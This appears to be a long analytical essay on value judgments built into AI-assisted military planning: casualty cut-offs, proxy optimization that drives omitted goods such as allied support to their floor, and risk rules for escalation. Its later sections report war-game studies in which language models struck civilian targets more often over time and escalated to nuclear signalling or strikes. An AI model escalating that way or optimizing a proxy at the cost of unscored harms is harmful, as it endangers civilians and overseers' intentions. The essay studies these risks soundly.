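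The two methods can treat new plans very differently, even though they look interchangeable here. Suppose a more aggressive version of the escort raises the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.76 but kills 900 civilians instead of 150. With a limit of 1,000 deaths and no penalty per death, the new version wins by 560 points to 550, because deaths below the limit don't lower the score. The system has accepted 750 more deaths for one percentage point of success. If it subtracted 0.25 points for each death, the new version would lose by 335 to 512.5.

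A penalty per death has the opposite weakness of never ruling anything out. If the government doubled the points for success because the strait had become more important, a penalty of 0.25 points per death would let guaranteed success offset 8,000 civilian deaths instead of 4,000. Designers can use a penalty and a limit together, and probably should, but then somebody has to choose both numbers.

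### What the law leaves open

The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but it allows some attacks on military targets that will also kill civilians. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule, called proportionality, sets no numerical limit. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce the harm.

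*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on military law and doctrine, includes a question about a strike likely to cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the strike may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly without deciding whether 15 is excessive. The law rules out some plans, but governments have set very different casualty limits that they consider lawful.

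### The American cut-off

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told the trade publication Defense Daily that the American number grew out of a strike that was called off. On October 7, 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar. A military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because the four people around Omar might have been civilians. Gersten, who headed the Predator cell, was sure they were bodyguards.

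Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. If the number was six and four people were near the target, the commander could fire without arguing with a lawyer. Gersten dislikes such numbers, so his account may not be neutral. But if he is right, the limit began at least partly as a way to let strikes go ahead, although human rights groups now defend it as a restraint.

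During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than about 30 civilians, the New York Times reported that July in an article archived by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved all of them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a reported figure of 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008.

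The Pentagon came to call this number the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. It determines only who has to approve a strike, not how heavily a plan should weigh each death or how many deaths it may cause. Software that treated 30 as an absolute limit would have been stricter than the policy. If the software had ignored the number, more than 50 decisions would not have gone to Rumsfeld. A planning system rewarded for speed will also tend to prefer a strike with an estimate of 29 deaths to a slightly better one with an estimate of 31, because approval takes time.

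The rule may have had an effect even though Washington approved more than 50 proposals and refused none. Commanders may have dropped or redesigned their worst proposals instead of submitting them, and a count of approvals doesn't measure how often that happened. Planners also used a computer model to stay under the number. It selected the weapon, fuze, angle and time of day that would do the most damage to the target with the fewest civilian deaths, according to a Human Rights Watch passage reprinted by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Where those two aims conflicted, someone had to decide how much damage to give up to reduce civilian deaths.

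In the later war against the Islamic State, the cut-off had several tiers, and a strike with a higher estimate of civilian deaths needed approval from a more senior commander. A former official explained the tiers to BuzzFeed News for *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, which reported that there was no clear-cut way to choose the values and that personnel often relied on subjective assessments. Gersten, by then a deputy commander of the campaign, recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilians. Austin told him to do what he saw best "100 times out of 100".

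The number also depended on the target. Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. A limit that rises with the value of the target amounts to a rough judgment of how many deaths each target is worth, even though nobody wrote it as a formula.

### Arguments over dropping the number

The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not been "effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replied that without some number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to less civilian harm. That is plausible, though campaigns with low cut-offs may also differ in how intense the fighting is.

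David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, makes the best case against a very low limit. For much of the campaign against the Islamic State, the limit was zero civilian deaths for most targets, and Deptula argues that this prolonged the war and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. A limit covers the civilians a strike kills, but not those who die because the strike did not happen. A planning system could count both, but an analyst can check how many people are in a building much more easily than how many the enemy would have murdered next month, so a commander who wants to strike can always claim a large number of lives saved.

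The estimates were also doubtful. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, said his team used old census figures. He also said the Pentagon had not checked its predictions against actual deaths since ground investigations stopped in 2015. He concluded that the cut-off served little purpose. But a bad estimate is at least as dangerous without a cut-off, because commanders still have to use it to judge proportionality.

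Leaders can loosen the rules without changing a numerical cut-off. The Daily Herald reported that in 2025 Secretary Hegseth let commanders approve strikes without higher-level authorization. He shared a CBS News story about the easing of the rules with the word "Correct". *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration also ended a program, launched in 2022, that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. Moving approval down the chain of command has much the same effect as raising a cut-off, since senior leaders see fewer of the strikes, even though a planning tool's code could stay the same.

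### A limit per strike and the total for a war

At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, Israel's military leadership issued an order authorizing mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike. Kingsley (2024) reported the order in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. In earlier wars with Hamas, the limit had been zero in some cases, five in others and rarely ten, according to The Jerusalem Post. A senior officer said the leadership raised the limit because it believed Israel faced an existential threat.

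Officers could now strike rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbors, instead of waiting until they were alone outside, according to a passage of the investigation that Political Wire quotes. The leadership had made a value judgment to accept more deaths in order to kill these militants sooner, even though they had not become more important.

A limit on civilian deaths per strike doesn't limit the total for a campaign. If each strike may kill up to 20 civilians, 100 strikes may kill 2,000 and 1,000 strikes may kill 20,000 without any officer breaking the rule. This matters for AI because targeting software is supposed to find more targets. Software that doubles the number of approved targets also doubles the number of deaths the rule permits, even though nobody has changed the limit per strike.

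One remedy is to cap total deaths as well as deaths per strike. Common Dreams quotes the investigation as saying that an Israeli order of October 8 allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and presents this order as replacing an earlier limit. Country News reports only that the military removed its limit on the daily total. If each strike endangered the maximum of 20 civilians, a daily cap of 500 would stop officers after 25 strikes, but it would still permit 15,000 deaths over a month.

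The Iran war shows how a few deaths per strike, or fewer, can add up to a large total. US forces made about 13,500 strikes, according to Hudson (2026), *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. In April 2026, US senators wrote to Hegseth that attacks in the US and Israeli campaign had led to more than 1,700 confirmed civilian deaths. Even if US strikes caused all of them, that would be about one death for every eight strikes. A campaign could reach the same total without any strike killing more than one civilian.

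Commanders might treat a cap on civilian deaths for the whole war as an allowance to use up, and once they reached it they would have to refuse a strike that killed one civilian and saved fifty. Hudson criticizes the lack of a different kind of rule, one requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would need a definition of "grave", but it would make leaders look at the total while they could still change course.

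### Soldiers' lives and civilians' lives

A government also has to decide how much risk its soldiers should take to spare foreign civilians. Suppose two snipers are holding a building, and an infantry assault is as likely to stop them as a bomb.

| Option | Soldiers killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry assault | 3 | 2 |
| Bomb | 0 | 20 |

The bomb saves three soldiers and kills 18 more civilians, so it scores better only if a soldier's death counts for more than six times as much as a civilian's. A limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike permits the bomb, while a limit of 10 forces the commander to send in the infantry or leave the snipers alone. The limit on civilian deaths therefore also determines how much danger soldiers face. If the software counts soldiers' deaths in its score but only caps civilian deaths, it will recommend the bomb whenever the cap allows it.

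Reasonable people disagree about the right ratio. In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued that, in territory a state does not control, its duty to protect its own soldiers comes before its duty to protect civilians who are not its citizens. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care around the other side's civilians as around their own. Programmers cannot find the right ratio in casualty data, and it would be odd to let them choose it, since the soldiers and their families have a stake in the choice and the foreign civilians have no vote.

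The soldiers at risk may also be allies, as they were in Mosul in March 2017. Reader Supported News' *Pete Hegseth's Hostility to Battlefield Restraint* describes how snipers had pinned down Iraqi troops, who asked for American help, and US commanders authorized a single 500-pound bomb. Someone has to decide whether a formula's term for "own deaths" includes allies, and leaving them out would make the American bomb look pointless.

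New options can ease the trade-off between destroying a target and protecting what is near it. When Iraqi forces put missile systems next to mosques in the years before the 2003 war, Deptula had his aircraft carry 500-pound bombs filled with cement, which could wreck a launcher without an explosion. An AI system that listed only explosive weapons would have left him to choose between sparing the missiles and endangering the mosque.

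### Deaths that nobody agreed to accept

The Mosul bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had hidden in the building, and more than 100 civilians sheltering there died. The general who approved the strike did not know they were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known. So the death toll does not show how many civilian deaths American commanders were willing to accept to kill two snipers.

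The strike on the school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, which reportedly resulted from outdated intelligence, also seems to belong in this category. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) puts the toll at more than 150 people, including 120 children. If a system mistakes a school for a military building and predicts no civilian deaths, the strike will fall within any limit on predicted deaths, even zero. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control over such decisions because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

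Mistaken identification and accepted harm meet in the word "expected". Let *q* be the chance that the target is not what the system takes it for, *d* the number of civilians who die if the identification is right, and *D* the number who die if it is wrong. Then

expected deaths = (1 − *q*) × *d* + *q* × *D*.

With *d* = 0, *D* = 150 and a 5% chance of error, the strike has 7.5 expected deaths, which exceeds a limit of 5. If the software assumes its identification is right, it reports zero. Whoever writes the rule has to specify which figure the limit applies to.

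### What language models have chosen

Drinkall ran one of the few experiments that estimate the deaths resulting from language models' choices. The experiment consisted of 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six imaginary countries, choosing from 30 possible actions, half of them strikes, over 14 turns. Drinkall assigned a number of deaths to each type of civilian target and each "dual-use" target, such as a port or power station, then averaged these numbers over the strikes each model selected.

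The average number of deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Over whole simulations, LLaMA-3.1 averaged 28.4 and Gemini-2.5 averaged 17.6. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military use also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

The models never saw any death counts, so these figures don't measure how many deaths each model was willing to cause. The description of a strike on a railway station, for example, mentioned delays to equipment and passengers but no deaths. Drinkall assigned it 30, the average of the three deadliest station attacks identified in a database of conflicts from 2015 to 2024. The figure for a hospital, 210, is the average of 60, 100 and 471. A rising average means that the models moved toward kinds of targets where past attacks had killed more people.

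A higher average number of deaths per strike does not have to mean more deaths in total. Ten strikes on bridges that kill 5 people each cause 50 deaths, while a single strike on a station that kills 30 people has a higher average but a lower total. In this case, though, the models also struck purely civilian targets more often in later turns.

The gap between 28.4 and 17.6 was not statistically significant after Drinkall corrected for multiple comparisons. A simpler measure, the number of strikes on purely civilian targets, gives firmer evidence that the models differed. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90, a difference that remained significant after the correction. Drinkall had no human players to compare with the models, and acknowledges that offering them so many strikes may have encouraged aggression.

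All three models are now old. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 gave legally compliant recommendations 92.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31% and 38.5%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without identifying them as legally protected, while the best models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several aims.

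The law does not set a number of acceptable deaths, so the test needed its own standard. Three experts in military law turned proportionality into a checklist based on past cases. Three language models, all of which were also being tested, applied the checklist by majority vote. A score of 92% therefore measures agreement with the checklist as those models applied it.

Even a perfect score would leave most of the value judgment unmeasured. Two models could both stay within the law while one recommended a strike with 20 expected deaths and the other recommended waiting for a chance to strike with 2. Researchers could test this more directly by describing the same strike repeatedly, changing only the expected number of civilian deaths, and recording the number at which each model stops recommending it. They could then repeat the test with soldiers at risk to see how many civilian deaths each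 model would accept to save one soldier.

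## What happens to credibility and alliances when the objective omits them

Allied support and a reputation for keeping promises are harder to quantify than civilian deaths, which planners can at least estimate. Designers are therefore more likely to leave them out of the formula, and omitting them gives them a weight of zero.

In the invented strait example, the original formula gave 800 points to plan A (strikes on the mainland), 550 to plan B (armed escort) and 475 to plan C (blockade and talks). If the strikes would lead two allies to close their bases to the government's forces, plan A would still score 800, because the formula has no term for allies. If the government deducts more than 250 points for the loss, plan B ranks first, and if it deducts more than 325, plan A ranks last. At the formula's own rates, 250 points offset 25 percentage points of success or the deaths of 500 of the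 state's own people. A minister might well decide that two bases are worth less than that, but one who sees only the ranking will not know that the loss of the bases needs to be weighed.

### The mathematics of omission

A program that searches through many plans can do more damage than one that scores three, because it tends to use up whatever the score ignores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this claim. They describe the world by a list of attributes, which here might be military pressure on an enemy and allied support. They assume that:

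- people want more of every attribute;
- the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another;
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall;
- the score rises with every attribute it includes, but omits at least one;
- the optimizer keeps going until it reaches the highest possible score.

Under these assumptions, if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Suppose allied support were still above its floor. The optimizer could reduce support slightly without lowering the score, and use the freed resources to increase military pressure, which would raise the score. So that state could not be final.

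In this invented example, *m* is military pressure and *s* is allied support. Neither can fall below zero, and shared resources limit them to *m*² + *s*² ≤ 100. The government values the two equally, so the true value is *m* + *s*, but the score includes only *m*. The campaign starts at *m* = 2 and *s* = 9.

| Military pressure (the score) | Most allied support still possible | True value |
|---|---|---|
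| 2 (start) | 9 (actual level) | 11 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Optimizing helps at first, which makes the problem easy to miss. The last unit of pressure uses up 4.4 units of support and leaves the government worse off than when it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a simulated system that recommends online content while ignoring content diversity and community well-being.

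Proving that the final state is bad takes a second theorem, which requires the omitted attribute's floor to be low enough. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that real floors may be higher. If treaties kept allied support from falling below 5 in the example, the optimizer would stop at a pressure of 8.7, where the true value is 13.7, well above the starting value. Under a simpler test that Neth proposes, optimization will end in a loss if some omitted good is above its floor today and every possible world with that good at its floor would be worse than today's. A small country that relies on its allies for defense probably meets this condition, but a country with few allies to lose may not.

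Adding the missing good to the objective doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study scores that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. The optimizer then ends up on the trade-off frontier, the set of plans that cannot be improved on one aim without losing on another, but it may be at a very bad point there. In the example, a score that counted pressure ten times as heavily as support would lead to a plan with about 9.95 of pressure and 1.0 of support. The true value would be 10.9, slightly below the start, even though the score included allied support. Cross and colleagues prove that such scores exist, but not that designers are likely to write one.

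### When leaving something out does little harm

Leaving something out of the objective cannot change the ranking of plans if every plan affects it equally. No ally cared how deep British and American depth charges exploded, so wartime analysts could safely leave allies out of that calculation.

Officers who draft three plans by hand will usually leave out anything that would outrage an ally, but a program that generates thousands has many more chances to find one that gains speed by losing allied support. Neth suggests that an imperfect measure may be fine if nobody optimizes it too hard.

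Designers can also use a measure that usually moves with the omitted good. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that whether this is safe depends on the measure's errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and vary less than the goal does, choosing ever higher scores keeps improving the goal. But they give an example in which enormous errors are more common and tend to come with low values of the goal. In that case, choosing the highest scores drives the goal toward its minimum, because those scores are mostly the result of errors.

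### Counting progress in Vietnam

*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) describes the US military's trouble finding useful measures in Vietnam. There was no steady front line to advance, and Washington never allowed a large ground invasion of North Vietnam. *The War in Numbers* (Moïse) explains that commanders therefore placed much of their hope in attrition. If the communists reached the "crossover point", when they lost people faster than they could replace them, their forces would shrink and they might eventually give up. *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) reports that official statistics put the crossover point in December 1966.

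The loss figures came mainly from counting bodies after battles. For every 100 known dead, headquarters added 28 people, later 35, who it assumed had died of wounds elsewhere or been permanently disabled. A low count could hurt an officer's chances of promotion. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded US forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled superiors telling him to make up a number when he didn't have one.

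Moïse nevertheless thinks that the estimates of total communist losses may have been about right or even too low, because so many people died of disease or under bombing where nobody could count them. The figures for enemy strength were less reliable. By mid-1967 analysts estimated well over 400,000 people, while the press had a figure of 297,000. Senior generals feared the reaction to an increase, and headquarters dropped the militias and political organizers from the total, which fell to 235,852. As the Tet Offensive began in January 1968, the official count of North Vietnamese troops in the South was 55,744. By July, headquarters had raised its figure for January to 93,501.

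Even perfect figures would have left out the political aim, a South Vietnamese government that could survive. Blanken and Lepore distinguish between the information a measure gives leaders and the behavior it rewards. The body count rewarded killing. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, commended a brigade for a reported 128 enemy dead at My Lai, where the victims turned out to be civilians. Robert McNamara later admitted that heavy firepower had undermined the effort to win over the population, but he still defended the body count by saying that "things you can count, you ought to count". That is a good reason to collect the number, but it doesn't justify promoting officers by it.

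Blanken and Lepore's model also helps explain why leaders were too optimistic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a high body count means progress of 80 out of 100 if a unit is pursuing the political aim, but only 20 if it is chasing the count. Leaders who think the two equally likely will estimate progress at 50. If every unit is chasing the count, actual progress is 20. A planning program that maximizes its score always behaves like the second kind of unit, so leaders should interpret its scores as they would that unit's body count.

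The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, measured something closer to the political aim. Officials graded each rural hamlet from A, where the government was firmly in control and providing services, to E, with a separate category for hamlets under the control of the National Liberation Front, the communist-led insurgents. The share graded A, B or C rose from 40% in January 1967 to 81% in early 1970, though only 4% earned an A. Moïse considers these grades more realistic than the body count. But the careers of the officers who influenced the grades depended on good results, and the government's lists left out some hamlets it did not run.

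The system also measured control more than loyalty. Suppose 6,000 people in a district live under the government and 4,000 under the insurgents. If bombing drives 2,000 of the 4,000 into government towns, the share under government control rises from 60% to 80%, although nobody has changed sides. Moïse notes that bombing and shelling did empty some insurgent areas. A planner told to maximize the government's share of the population would count that bombing as a success.

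### The analysts who distrusted the figures

Some of the best criticism came from people who liked numbers, so it would be unfair to blame all this on them. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau argued that the war was going badly, using the kinds of statistics McNamara trusted. McNamara was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it never happened again.

Alain Enthoven's systems analysts at the Pentagon disputed the crossover point. They found that the communists started most of the fighting and could therefore limit their own losses by fighting less. If so, sending more American troops would not necessarily push those losses above replacements. *How Much Is Enough?*, by Enthoven and Smith, recounts this and argues that the war suffered from too little analysis. They had their own office to defend, but the finding was a serious objection to attrition and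 was based on data. A study under Henry Kissinger also used the hamlet grades to estimate how much of the countryside each side actually controlled, according to a participant's account in Small Wars Journal.

Unlike battalion commanders, the analysts were not promoted for high body counts, which gave them an advantage. The same figures can help someone understand a war but do harm when they become a target.

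### Target approval over Kosovo

In NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia, military efficiency conflicted with allied consent. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air operations, wanted to strike power supplies, bridges and government buildings in Belgrade from the first night. NATO's 19 members had agreed to a much more gradual campaign, and several governments reviewed sensitive targets. France refused some of them, including bridges in Belgrade. Short complained about these restrictions to a Senate committee that October.

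A score based on damage per sortie would probably have favored Short's plan. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, used broader measures of success. In his memoir *Waging Modern War* (2001), he writes that these included keeping the alliance together, avoiding aircraft losses and hurting Serbian forces. Cohesion also had military value because many of the aircraft flew from Italian bases. Serbia gave in after 78 days with the alliance intact.

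This does not prove that Clark was right. Serbian forces expelled hundreds of thousands of Kosovo Albanians during those weeks. A faster campaign might have spared some of them, but it might also have split NATO.

Consent is also different from cohesion. A good model might have predicted that France would complain about a strike on the bridges but stay in the alliance, and the strike would then have been acceptable by the test of cohesion. But France was sharing the responsibility and the risk, which gave it a claim to be asked, and predicting that it would tolerate the strike would not have satisfied that claim.

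### Whether credibility is worth paying for

Analysts agree that alliances exist, even if they disagree about the value of those alliances. Credibility, meaning other governments' belief that a state will carry out its threats and promises, is harder to account for because scholars disagree about whether fighting for it achieves anything.

Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a state's commitments are connected. If it gives way in one place, adversaries will expect it to give way elsewhere, so a reputation for action can be worth fighting for even when the territory is not. He thought the United States had fought in Korea to protect its reputation, and that this justified some 30,000 American deaths.

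Daryl Press disagreed in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats in crises and found that they looked mainly at the opponent's present power and interests. Nikita Khrushchev let several deadlines over Berlin pass between 1958 and 1961, for instance, but American officials continued to take Soviet threats seriously. Jonathan Mercer had reached a partly similar conclusion in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), for psychological reasons. People tend to explain behavior they dislike by character and behavior they welcome by circumstances. An adversary welcomes a state's retreat, so it attributes the retreat to circumstances rather than weakness. Allies are disappointed by the same retreat and may well blame the state's character.

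The skeptics' view of reputation is still disputed. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) found statistically that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Reputation may affect whether a challenger starts a crisis, even if leaders look at power and interests once it has begun, as Press found.

In March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant defense secretary, weighted American aims in South Vietnam as 70% avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the American reputation as a guarantor, 20% keeping territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% giving the South Vietnamese a better life. If Press is right, most of the stated reason for fighting rested on a mistaken prediction about how defeat would affect that reputation.

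The strait example has the same difficulty. If each civilian death subtracts 0.25 points, the escort beats the strikes by 512.5 points to 425. The strikes come first again if the designers give them a bonus of more than 87.5 points for showing resolve, and 87.5 points is the penalty for 350 civilian deaths. A follower of Schelling might accept the bonus, while a follower of Press would say it rewards something of no value. Leaving credibility out isn't neutral either, because it assumes by default that Press is right.

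Credibility is also mostly a means to other things, such as deterring the next blockade. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which even a small reward for an intermediate goal keeps an optimizer from ever moving on to the final one. A planner that earned points for each show of resolve could similarly keep recommending more of them. Scoring plans by their estimated reduction in the chance of future attacks would be safer, though the estimate would still depend on which theory of deterrence the analysts believed.

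### Proxies, constraints and review

A proxy for allied support, such as the number of bases that remain open, is easy to add to a formula. This one would count the closures under plan A, but it would miss an ally that kept its bases open and stopped sharing intelligence. A program that searched for high scores might find plans with that result. Several proxies together would leave fewer gaps, but they could still miss effects that nobody can measure.

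A constraint can protect the alliance without giving it a weight in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an optimizer that must hold omitted attributes at their current level. In the numerical example, keeping allied support at 9 would let military pressure rise from 2 to about 4.4, for a true value of 13.4. That is safer than letting support fall to zero, but the best result, 14.1, requires accepting some strain on the alliance. Similarly, a rule against any plan that loses a base would exclude plan A even if the base were nearly useless. Neth adds that people would have to measure the omitted goods to know that they were staying constant, and designers often omitted them because they were hard to measure.

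Human reviewers can account for things the objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly revising the objective can keep the optimizer improving the true value, provided that the optimizer doesn't waste resources and people make each revision before the world has changed too much. Reviewers may not have time to do this when a headquarters strikes a thousand targets in a day. Neth also discusses stopping the optimizer when things get worse, but an ally's resentment may not show until the government next asks for help.

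The best way to check allied consent is probably to ask the allies about the few plans that leaders are seriously considering. A government can ask before a campaign, and about whole classes of targets, even if it can't ask about every strike. Asking won't work for credibility, since an adversary has a strong reason to lie about what would impress it. To check credibility, the staff could rank the plans with and without the bonus for resolve. If the same plan ranks first both times, leaders can ignore the dispute between Schelling and Press. If the top plan changes, someone with political authority has to decide how much weight to give each theory.

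## How much risk of escalation and catastrophe a plan accepts

The formula for reopening the strait still gives no weight to the risk of a wider war, although plan A (strikes on the mainland) has a 10% chance of starting one. To include that risk, someone has to decide how bad a wider war would be and how risk-averse to be. The second decision is easy to mistake for a question of statistics.

### Averages and worst cases

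Suppose a wider war counts as a loss of 2,000 points. A risk-neutral minister cares only about averages, so she regards a 3% chance of that war as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 60 points (0.03 × 2,000). A risk-averse minister would give up more than 60 points to eliminate that chance. The most she would give up, perhaps 100 points or 500, shows how risk-averse she is.

Designers can put risk aversion into a formula with conditional value at risk, a measure that banks also use. They choose a share of the outcomes, such as the worst 5%, and penalize each plan for its average loss within that share. In 100 hypothetical runs of plan B, the armed escort, three lead to a wider war, so the average loss over all the runs is 60 points. The worst five runs include those three wars and two runs without a war, so their average loss is 3/5 × 2,000 = 1,200. Plan A leads to war in ten runs out of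 100, so its worst five runs are all wars and their average loss is 2,000.

The table applies each rule to the war alone. The other terms stay as they were, including 0.25 points for each civilian death.

| Plan (invented) | Score before counting war | Average loss from war | New score | Loss from war in worst 5% | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strikes on the mainland | 425 | 200 | 225 | 2,000 | −1,575 |
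| B: armed escort | 512.5 | 60 | **452.5** | 1,200 | −687.5 |
| C: blockade and talks | 462.5 | 20 | 442.5 | 400 | **62.5** |

The escort scores 10 points higher on average than plan C, the blockade and talks. If the formula instead scores each plan by its worst 5% of outcomes, plan C scores 750 points higher. Even a formula that gave 98.5% of its weight to the average and only 1.5% to the worst cases would favor plan C.

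However, looking at even rarer outcomes can favor a less cautious plan. In the worst 1% of runs, all three plans lead to war, so each loses 2,000 points and the escort comes first again. An official who changed 5% to 1% to be more careful would get a plan with three times the risk of war.

### Why forecasts cannot choose the rule

Both rules use the same forecasts. If a government could repeat the crisis 10,000 times and the escort led to war in 300 of them, that would confirm the 3% figure, but ministers would still have to choose a rule. Averages make most sense when losses are frequent and gains elsewhere can offset them, as with fires for an insurer that covers thousands of houses. A homeowner pays more for fire insurance than her average loss, but not because she has misjudged the chance of a fire. A state facing nuclear war is more like the homeowner, since it may not survive to make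 up the loss later.

Someone who prefers averages can reply that if a wider war is so terrible, its penalty should be more than 2,000 points. With any penalty above 2,500, plan C also has the best average score. This is a fair point, because a designer who raises the penalty for war and adds a separate penalty for the worst cases may be counting the same fear twice. The worst-5% rule also ignores some reductions in risk. If planners cut plan A's chance of war from 10% to 6%, its score under the rule would not improve, because its worst 5% of outcomes would still all be wars. With the 2,000-point penalty, its average score would improve by 80 points.

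Forecasts still matter a great deal once someone has chosen a rule. If the rule is to compare average outcomes, the escort is the better choice only while its chance of war is below 3.5%, and wars are too rare for anyone to tell 3% from 4% with confidence. Leaders also need to know whether a percentage refers to one operation or to many. A headquarters that approved 70 operations, each with an independent 1% chance of starting a wider war, would have about an even chance of starting at least one.

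### The case against caution

Thomas Schelling gave the best-known reason to accept some risk of catastrophe. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked how a state could threaten nuclear war when carrying out the threat would be suicidal. His answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state can put its forces on alert close to the enemy's, where an accident or a panicking officer might start a war neither government wants. Both sides then bear that risk until one gives way, and the side that tolerates more of it tends to win. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Herman Kahn similarly saw escalation as a competition in risk-taking, in which the fear that the other side will overreact serves as a deterrent.

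A state that is known to avoid risk may invite pressure. Suppose a hostile neighbor has closed a strait, and it values keeping the strait closed at 60 points and a wider war at -2,000. The neighbor will tolerate up to a 3% chance of war. If the state's planning software never recommends anything with more than a 1% chance of war, the neighbor can keep the strait closed by raising the risk of every way of reopening it to slightly above 1%.

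Part of this argument is a forecast, and either rule can take it into account. If talks encouraged the neighbor to close the strait again later, the total chance of war under plan C might be 4% instead of 1%. Plan C would then score 382.5 on averages and −1,137.5 on the worst 5%, and the escort would score higher on both. Schelling's argument therefore shows that a cautious-looking plan may be riskier than it seems, but not that risk aversion is a mistake. The neighbor can reason the same way. If both governments raise the risk to outlast each other, they may reach a chance of war that neither would have accepted at the start.

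### Three models in a nuclear crisis

A language model has no visible rule for handling risk, so researchers have to infer one from its choices. In one of the first well-known attempts, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had each of five models control eight imaginary nations in a simulated 14-day crisis. All five models escalated to some degree, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model a cooperative assistant, escalated most. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models were sometimes more aggressive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military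 AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later study found similar escalation in 12 models of the next generation, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Newer models have since replaced both generations.

The most discussed recent experiment is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they intended to do. They then privately chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.

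Eight of the 30 actions involved conceding something to the opponent, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only through the game's random accidents, which made an action one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen.

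Reports of the study disagree about its best-known number. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signals instead. The paper contains both figures:

- In 95% of games, or 20 of 21, both sides at least engaged in nuclear signaling, for example by announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.
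- In 95% of games, at least one side reached 450 or higher on Payne's scale of severity, which runs up to 1,000. An action at 450 is a tactical nuclear strike on a military target.

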